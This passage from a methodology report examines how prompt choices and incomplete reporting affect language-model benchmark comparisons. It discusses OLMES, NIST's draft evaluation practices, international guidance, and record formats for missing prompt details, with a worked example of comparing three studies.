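The results support two of OLMES's choices. Five examples beat none, and the multiple-choice format becomes more useful as models grow. Other results count against using a single prompt per task and marking answers right or wrong, as OLMES does. For three benchmarks, OLMES prescribes subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question. This method separated the small models from chance better than the alternatives did, but it was the worst at tracking their progress. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on larger models is limited because it comes from only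 three. They also concede that a setup can give a clear signal while measuring something narrow.

Qian and colleagues' most striking example is a set of six Norwegian models that differ only in their training data. Two setups, both using five examples and the best score over several prompts, produced rankings with a Kendall's tau of −0.6, meaning they disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models. The training data that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other, so a developer using these rankings to choose training data would have made opposite decisions. However, the second setup used the multiple-choice format, which was the least informative for models this small in their own results, so some of the reversal may be noise.

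### What NIST asks evaluators to report

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. They cover choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. NIST took comments until March 31 and does not appear to have published a final version. In November it sought comments on a separate draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

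NIST AI 800-2 covers the evaluation protocol, meaning all the procedures that produce a score, including the prompts. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, lists the draft's four design principles: comparability between models, external validity (how closely the test resembles real use), cost control, and performance optimization, which is NIST's term for elicitation. Comparability can conflict with performance optimization. OLMES settles such conflicts in advance for its ten benchmarks, while NIST asks evaluators to document the settings they choose.

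The NIST draft discusses prompt sensitivity and sensitivity analyses, in which an evaluator changes a setting and measures the effect. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, even though changes in format "may introduce random or systematic variations".

According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft lists the scaffold, budgets and stopping conditions as protocol settings for agents. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers internet access a particularly important choice because a model might look up the answers.

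CAISI wants reports to include standard errors or confidence intervals and to make no claims beyond what the benchmark covers. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as the average, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results allow the paired comparison that Miller recommends, and transcripts let outsiders check whether a low score comes from wrong answers or from a rule that failed to extract the model's answers.

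### Two objections to the draft

The Princeton researchers want NIST to ask for more than a record of the settings. They draw on a study of 14 leading models with over 500 benchmark runs, in which agents often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts but failed when a request was worded differently. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. An evaluator who documents one prompt perfectly would miss both problems.

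They therefore propose that evaluators run each task several times, vary the wording, and report how much the results change. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per item as a setting, since more runs reduce uncertainty but cost more. The Princeton researchers think repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because users can learn to avoid tasks that a model always fails but can't plan around unpredictable failures.

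The proposal would provide the information that disclosure leaves out, but a strict requirement could be expensive for agents. ARC Prize's cheapest run of GPT-6 Astra cost over $17,000, so running each task five times, as the Princeton researchers did in their own study, would cost about $87,000 before testing any rewordings. NIST could reasonably require repeats and rewordings for cheap question-and-answer tests and accept them on a small sample of tasks for expensive tests.

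The Box Commons raises the separate concern that people without technical training increasingly rely on evaluation results, for example in certification and insurance. A full protocol is of little use to an insurer who sees only the score. Reporting a range of scores across prompts would inform such readers better than listing the settings, because the result itself would include the uncertainty.

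### The July 2026 international guidance

*Best Practice*, a document for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks, builds on NIST's draft and links to the draft's initial version. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts it. The members completed it around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

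NAAIMES separates two parts of comparability that NIST's principle combines. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ depending on the purpose of the evaluation, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. The distinction is useful, but the two parts are not independent. As the MMLU dispute showed, a scoring rule that looks only for a letter can treat two models differently if only one tends to reply with a letter.

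The guidance is vaguer about when to hold prompts constant. Its only example is a test of whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model, and it doesn't cover the more common case of ranking two companies' models.

It is much more specific about tuning. Evaluators should record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including settings they later discarded. They should also divide the items into separate sets: 2 to 5 for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. This would make scores on a small benchmark less precise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the final set would contain about 40 to 59. For a model that scores 77%, the standard error would rise from 3.0 points to between 5.5 and 6.7. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more. For GPQA Diamond,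 tuning on a different set of science questions would make more sense.

Evaluators should keep the prompt templates, inference and scoring settings, model version, model provider and exact code version with each set of logs. They should also report the reasoning effort next to the score. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which can change its capabilities.

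The guidance doesn't cover interpreting results, building new benchmarks or evaluating agents. For scaffold design, it refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents. Leaving out agent evaluations is a serious gap for comparability in 2026, because the evaluator's choices have some of their largest effects on ARC-AGI-3 and other agent benchmarks. NAAIMES also doesn't ask evaluators to test how much the final score depends on the prompt, so an evaluator could follow all of its tuning advice and still publish a lead that would disappear with another reasonable prompt.

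### Prescription against disclosure

Using the notation of the first section, suppose one evaluator tests model A with setup *p* and another tests model B with setup *p′*. The gap between their scores has two parts:

```
S(A; p) − S(B; p′) = [ S(A; p) − S(B; p) ] + [ S(B; p) − S(B; p′) ]
                       gap between models      effect of the setup on B
```

The ARC-Challenge scores above are a real example. Llama-3-8B scored 78.6% on Meta's model card, and Llama-2-13B scored 59.4% on Hugging Face's leaderboard, a gap of 19.2 points. Meta also tested Llama-2-13B with its own setup and got 67.6%. The difference between the models therefore accounts for 11.0 points of the gap, and the difference in setup accounts for the other 8.2.

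If both evaluators disclose their setups, a reader can see that *p* and *p′* differ, but someone has to run Llama-2-13B with Meta's setup to find that the difference changes the score by 8.2 points. Full disclosure makes that run possible if the model is still available and the evaluator can afford it. Many published results lack even that disclosure. Ghaderi (2026) audited well-known agent benchmark papers after finding that scores for the same model on the same benchmark often disagreed. In many cases, the published material did not show whether the scaffold, the sampling settings or something else caused the disagreement.

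A prescribed setup removes the part of the gap that comes from testing the models differently, but the remaining gap still depends on which setup is prescribed. Llama-3-8B leads by 11.0 points when both models get the multiple-choice format and by 0.8 when both get the leaderboard's cloze format. Both comparisons are fair in the sense that the models get the same test, so whoever writes the standard has to decide which test is more informative. Gu and colleagues explain their decision and show the evidence for it, so readers can dispute it.

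A fixed prompt also becomes outdated. Gu and colleagues left written reasoning, generated answers, answer extraction and chat messages to future work, but evaluating most leading models now requires rules for all of these. Evaluators often can't apply the 2024 rules to closed models, because the models' interfaces don't provide the token probabilities. Llama-3-70B, one of the models Gu and colleagues tested, already scored 97.7% on ARC-Easy, which leaves little room to distinguish stronger models.

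A given template also suits some models better than others. Mai and Liang had to reword their single MMLU template before it worked for Claude. NAAIMES warns that models trained on a benchmark's format may score higher than they would on unfamiliar material, and a public standard gives developers a known format to train on. Revising the template would help with both problems, but new scores would not be comparable with old ones unless someone reran the older models.

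Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and he has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. That history suggests that a shared test can be useful even if some of its settings are arbitrary. It better supports using a fixed prompt to track progress than treating the score as a measure of everything a model can do.

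Evaluators can combine the two approaches by running one fixed setup as a reference and reporting any tuned result separately with its full protocol, much as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses. The main obstacle is probably companies' incentives. Google reported an ordinary 5-shot MMLU score for Gemini Ultra in its technical report but advertised a higher one, and neither OLMES nor NIST's voluntary practices can stop a company from doing the same.

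## Recording prompt elements that some studies omit

NIST's draft asks evaluators to report their prompts, and OLMES supplies standard prompts, but many published results follow neither. A table that combines these results will have gaps. A study that mentions no worked examples may have used none, or it may have used five without reporting them.

### A framework with an optional prompt entry

In June 2025, Carro and colleagues published a framework for describing capability evaluations. It has seven main elements:

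| Element | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluation target | the capability and the purpose of the evaluation |
| Task | the response format and the number of steps and interactions |
| Evaluated subject | the system's identity and its operating conditions, such as temperature and tools |
| System inputs | the test dataset and the prompt techniques |
| Evaluation instance | the criteria for a good answer, and who or what applies them |
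| Measurement | metrics and baselines |
| Result analysis | qualitative and statistical analysis, and future work |

"Prompt techniques" include templates, few-shot examples and chain-of-thought prompting. Temperature and tools belong to a different entry, and answer extraction has no entry of its own. An evaluator could therefore complete the prompt entry and still omit something that changes the score.

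Carro and colleagues call the framework "descriptive rather than normative". It organizes the terms and methods that evaluators already use, without requiring any of them. They note that not every evaluation will include every element, such as prompt techniques. Their appendix also recommends reporting the full prompts. This is compatible with leaving out an element, since a report can say that the evaluation lacked it, but Carro and colleagues give no rule for recording an absent element.

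Carro and colleagues apply the framework to three published papers. In the first, Bai and colleagues (2023) had language models write exam questions and grade other models' answers. The prompt entry for this paper lists zero-shot and 5-shot for models without supervised fine-tuning, which covers six of the eight models in the main evaluation. It lists nothing for the two fine-tuned models, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT. The entry for the second paper is "Not Reported". In the third, Rasheed and colleagues (2024) tested seven models on ten programming tasks. Carro and colleagues describe the prompting technique as "standardized zero-shot instruction prompting" because the task descriptions came without examples.

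The other rows of their table use similar labels. The baselines entry for Rasheed and colleagues is "Not used", and the statistical analysis entry for Bai and colleagues is "Not reported". In practice, the table already separates what evaluators did not do from what they did not mention.

### Four meanings of an empty entry

That distinction can go further. The following classification is a proposal and not part of the framework. An empty prompt entry can have four meanings:

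| Meaning | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The element does not apply | an instruction, when the evaluator only compares the probabilities of two sentences | "not applicable" |
| The evaluator left it out on purpose | worked examples in a zero-shot test | "none" |
| The evaluator used it but did not report it | a prompt that a developer keeps private | "not reported" |
| A software default decided it | the reasoning effort, when the evaluator leaves it unset | the software, its version and the default value |

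Two evaluators' setups match on the system message if both deliberately left it out, but they may not match if neither evaluator reported whether it used one. A default is as informative as a deliberate choice if the record gives its value. Naming the software is not enough, because defaults change. For example, ARC Prize reworded its default system prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8.

*Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (2024) recommends reporting exact prompts, but accepts summaries and examples when confidentiality prevents researchers from publishing what users wrote. In those cases, researchers should mark the prompt as withheld so that readers don't mistake a summary for the full text.

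Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer used a prompt element without reporting it. Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* that developers' own evaluations had found that few-shot prompts beat zero-shot ones, while many independent evaluations found no consistent benefit. They wondered whether the developers had optimized their prompts or selected their examples without disclosing it. The independent evaluators may also have chosen worse examples, but nobody can check without the prompts.

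"Zero-shot" means only that a prompt contains no examples. In the notation of the first section, the set of examples *e* is empty, but there is still a template *t*, even if it adds nothing to the item. The template's wording can matter a great deal, as Kojima and colleagues' zero-shot answer cues showed on StrategyQA. Evaluators can leave out examples, a role or a system message, but every record should have a prompt entry that notes these omissions and includes the remaining text.

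### How often papers leave out their prompts

*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of omitted prompt elements, covering 286 software engineering papers from three leading conferences. An earlier count in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) covers evaluations of closed models, mainly ChatGPT. Two medical reviews, *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* and *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, checked smaller sets of studies.

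| Subject of the studies | Number of studies | Share that reported prompts | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | about 210 | 91% | the prompts used to query the model |
| Cancer treatment decisions | 31 | 74% | enough detail to reproduce the prompt |
| Software engineering | 286 | 70% | the prompt word for word |
| Health chatbots | 38 | 34% | the exact system message or template |

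Differences in what counted as reporting a prompt may explain much of the variation. Among the health chatbot studies, another 47% gave part of the prompt, so only 18% gave none of it. Most of the health chatbot studies and many of the software engineering papers present new tools instead of comparing models, so the figures don't show how often benchmark reports omit prompts.

Korn and colleagues' data also don't distinguish "none" from "not reported". About 108 of their 286 papers name no prompting technique. The researchers recorded a technique only if the paper named it, so this group probably includes both papers that used a plain zero-shot prompt and papers that used a technique without mentioning it.

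A complete prompt can still be hard to use if other details are missing. Only 16% of the software engineering papers gave the exact model version, and only 3 of the 31 cancer studies fully reported settings such as temperature. Someone who copies the prompt may therefore run it on a different model version or with different settings.

Korn and colleagues suggest that page limits lead authors to cut prompts, and that many researchers regard the wording as an implementation detail. They also surveyed reviewers for these conferences. Of the 89 whose answers they analyzed, only 69% considered the exact prompt essential, so an author who omits it may well get reviewers who don't object.

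### What record formats do with missing fields

*Every Eval Ever* is a shared format and public collection for evaluation results, created by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report that it held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. The format requires information about the source, the model and the result, but the generation settings are optional, as is the separate file that can hold prompts and the model's answers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that contributors can leave fields blank so that the collection doesn't lose valuable data.

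In this format, contributors omit the value of any unknown setting, which is then recorded as absent "rather than silently defaulted". Without this rule, a program might fill an empty temperature field with 0, and readers would take that for the evaluator's choice. Batzner and colleagues apply the same principle to conflicting results by keeping both disputed MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B as valid records, with the difference in harness visible in the metadata.

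Most settings are missing. An average of 23% of records give the temperature when the 31 source formats are weighted equally. The field for the platform that ran the model is "Unreported" for 81% of runs and "Unknown" for another 18%. Readers can't compare platforms in either case, but "Unknown" shows that the source or contributor considered the question.

One of the collection's conversion programs does fill in missing scores. When it imports results from the LM Evaluation Harness and finds no numeric score for an answer, it records a 0 and marks the answer wrong. Someone analyzing individual answers could then mistake a missing score for a wrong answer by the model.

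The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* includes comments on what to enter when a source doesn't name its evaluation library. One comment suggests "custom" for non-standard code, and another prefers "unknown". "Unknown" is better for an unnamed library, because "custom" would imply, without evidence, that the evaluator wrote new code.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a display layer for this collection. The cards show readers what is missing, without grading completeness or requiring evaluators to fill in every field. A warning for non-specialists can read, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

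That wording doesn't quite match the criteria for the warning. For ordinary benchmarks, the warning appears when a result lacks either of two required fields, temperature or the maximum number of output tokens. Agent benchmarks also require the harness, the plan and the limits. An ordinary benchmark result that included its prompt would still trigger the warning if it omitted the temperature. If it included both required fields, it would avoid the warning even without a prompt. Reuel and colleagues' finding that 96.5% of results lack at least one required field therefore doesn't measure how many omit the prompt.

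They also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. Developers' records contained none of the required fields, and outside evaluators' records contained 17% of them on average. Developers could most easily supply the missing information about their own tests.

Two other proposals, Audit Cards and *STREAM (ChemBio)*, concern written reports. Audit Cards describe the context of an evaluation, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for how developers' model reports disclose tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. In Reuel and colleagues' comparison, both partly cover what a report should contain, but neither includes a data format for individual runs. They can lead an author to mention a prompt element, but they don't provide a field that software could check for a missing value.

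### The case for a light record

A practical reason not to require too much, according to Reuel and colleagues, is that forms filled in by hand repeat work evaluators have already done for model reports. Researchers also have not widely adopted such forms, and a strict format would exclude most existing results. Carro and colleagues want their framework to stay simple enough for people without technical training, and it covers systems that take no written prompt.

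These are good reasons to avoid long forms, but weaker reasons not to require a status for each prompt element. Choosing between "none", "not applicable" and "default" takes seconds, and software can often copy the rest from the logs. *Every Eval Ever* already has converters for three common evaluation libraries. In an agent test, where the prompt changes at every step, the evaluator can link to the exact version of the harness code instead of copying thousands of prompts.

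The requirement should apply only to people who ran the evaluation. Someone who copies a score from an old paper can't know what its authors left out on purpose, and should be able to enter "not reported". That way, the old result stays in the collection without looking more complete than it is.

A more serious objection is that a status can be misleading. An evaluator who tried several system messages and discarded them might enter "none", which is accurate for the final run but omits the earlier attempts. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues warn that factsheets completed after an evaluation can cover up questionable practices and give "a false sense of quality". They propose a step-by-step protocol in which evaluators register their plan in advance and later explain any departures from it.

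Registration would show whether an evaluator had planned to omit an element, but it takes much more work than a status field. It is most worthwhile when a result will support a safety or purchasing decision. For a routine benchmark run, a status and a saved copy of the prompt would be better than most current records.

### A sample record for three studies

Suppose three studies each test one model (A, B or C) on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The models reason only when asked. Study A runs its model twice, once with worked examples and once without.

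| Element | Study A | Study B | Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | published file | same file | same file |
| Worked examples | five in one run, none in the other | same five | none |
| Request to reason | none | none | none |
| System message | none | none | not reported |
| Temperature | 0 | library default, version 2.1 (0) | 0 |
| Answer extraction | last matching letter | same rule | same rule |
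| Prompt for a judge model | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| 5-shot score | 72% | 78% | – |
| Zero-shot score | 70% | – | 77% |

The 5-shot scores from Studies A and B are directly comparable. Study B used a default temperature, which is recorded and matches Study A's. Model B leads by 6 points, about three times the standard error of the gap (1.9 points, assuming independent runs).

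Studies A and C are only partly comparable, because Model C's evaluator may have used a system message that raised or lowered its score. Model C's 7-point lead in the zero-shot runs is evidence that it is better, but how much better is uncertain.

The scores from Studies B and C don't show which model is better. Study B's model scored one point higher, but its prompt had five examples and Study C's had none, and Study C's system message is unknown.

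Comparing B and C through Study A is unsafe because it requires gaps to be comparable between 5-shot and zero-shot prompts. B beats A by 6 points with five examples in the prompt, and C beats A by 7 points with none, so this comparison would put C ahead of B by one point.

If the record had left Study C's system message blank, a reader might have assumed that the study used none and treated A and C as directly comparable. Leaving out every default might have led the same reader to reject the valid comparison between A and B.

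### What to do about a missing entry

Readers who find "not reported" in a record can ask the authors, rerun the test, compare only similar results, or state a range. The suggested order is a matter of judgment, as neither the framework nor the record formats specify one.

Asking the researchers for missing details takes the least effort, and in 2023 it produced Meta's MMLU prompt for LLaMA. The EvalEval Coalition invites developers to flag missing numbers for their models in an issue tracker or through each record's correction path. An answer based on saved code is more reliable than one from memory. If Study C's authors confirmed that they had used no system message, A and C would become directly comparable, but B and C still would not, because their examples differ.

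Rerunning the test can show how much the missing element matters. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) reports a rerun of the GSM8K math problems on Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023. Meta had reported a score of 29% without publishing its prompt. The researchers got 7% without chain-of-thought prompting and 43% with it. They used only about 200 test questions, roughly 15% of the total, but both scores differ from Meta's by too much to be due to chance. Neither prompt reproduced the published result, so the rerun did not show what Meta had done.

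A rerun also requires access to the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in its study could no longer be queried in August 2026. For Study C, an evaluator would do better to run models A and B now, with a fully recorded zero-shot prompt, than to wait until one of them becomes unavailable.

A rerun can produce a different score for reasons other than the prompt. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared individual answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different test items because the row order had changed during data processing. On another, the official record contained empty answers from one model, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced text and some correct answers. Saved outputs let them find these causes, which average scores alone would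 have hidden.

If nobody can recover the missing entry, a reviewer can group results with matching setups. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) avoided comparing numbers across papers when protocol differences changed what the numbers measured. When a paper lacked the relevant details, they kept only a narrower qualitative claim. In the sample record, a reviewer could put A and B in a 5-shot table, and A and C in a zero-shot table with a note about the system message. Results labeled "not reported" should not be grouped together, since their prompts may be entirely different.

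The remaining option is to state a range. Suppose the missing element could have changed model C's score by anything from *l* to *h* points compared with Study A's setup. Then:

```
observed gap − h  ≤  gap under Study A's setup  ≤  observed gap − l
```

If tests on similar models suggest that a system message changes scores by at most 3 points in either direction, C's lead over A is between 4 and 10 points. Chance adds 3.9 points on each side at the 95% level, which widens the range to between 0.1 and 13.9 points. C is probably still ahead, but the recorded details are not enough to claim a 7-point lead.

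The limits have to come from tests of the same kind of element on similar models, because prompt sensitivity varies too much for one margin to suit every model. For Llama-2-13B on GSM8K, the two reruns alone span 36 points. A range that wide would overlap with those of many other models, so a reviewer should leave such a score out of a ranking.
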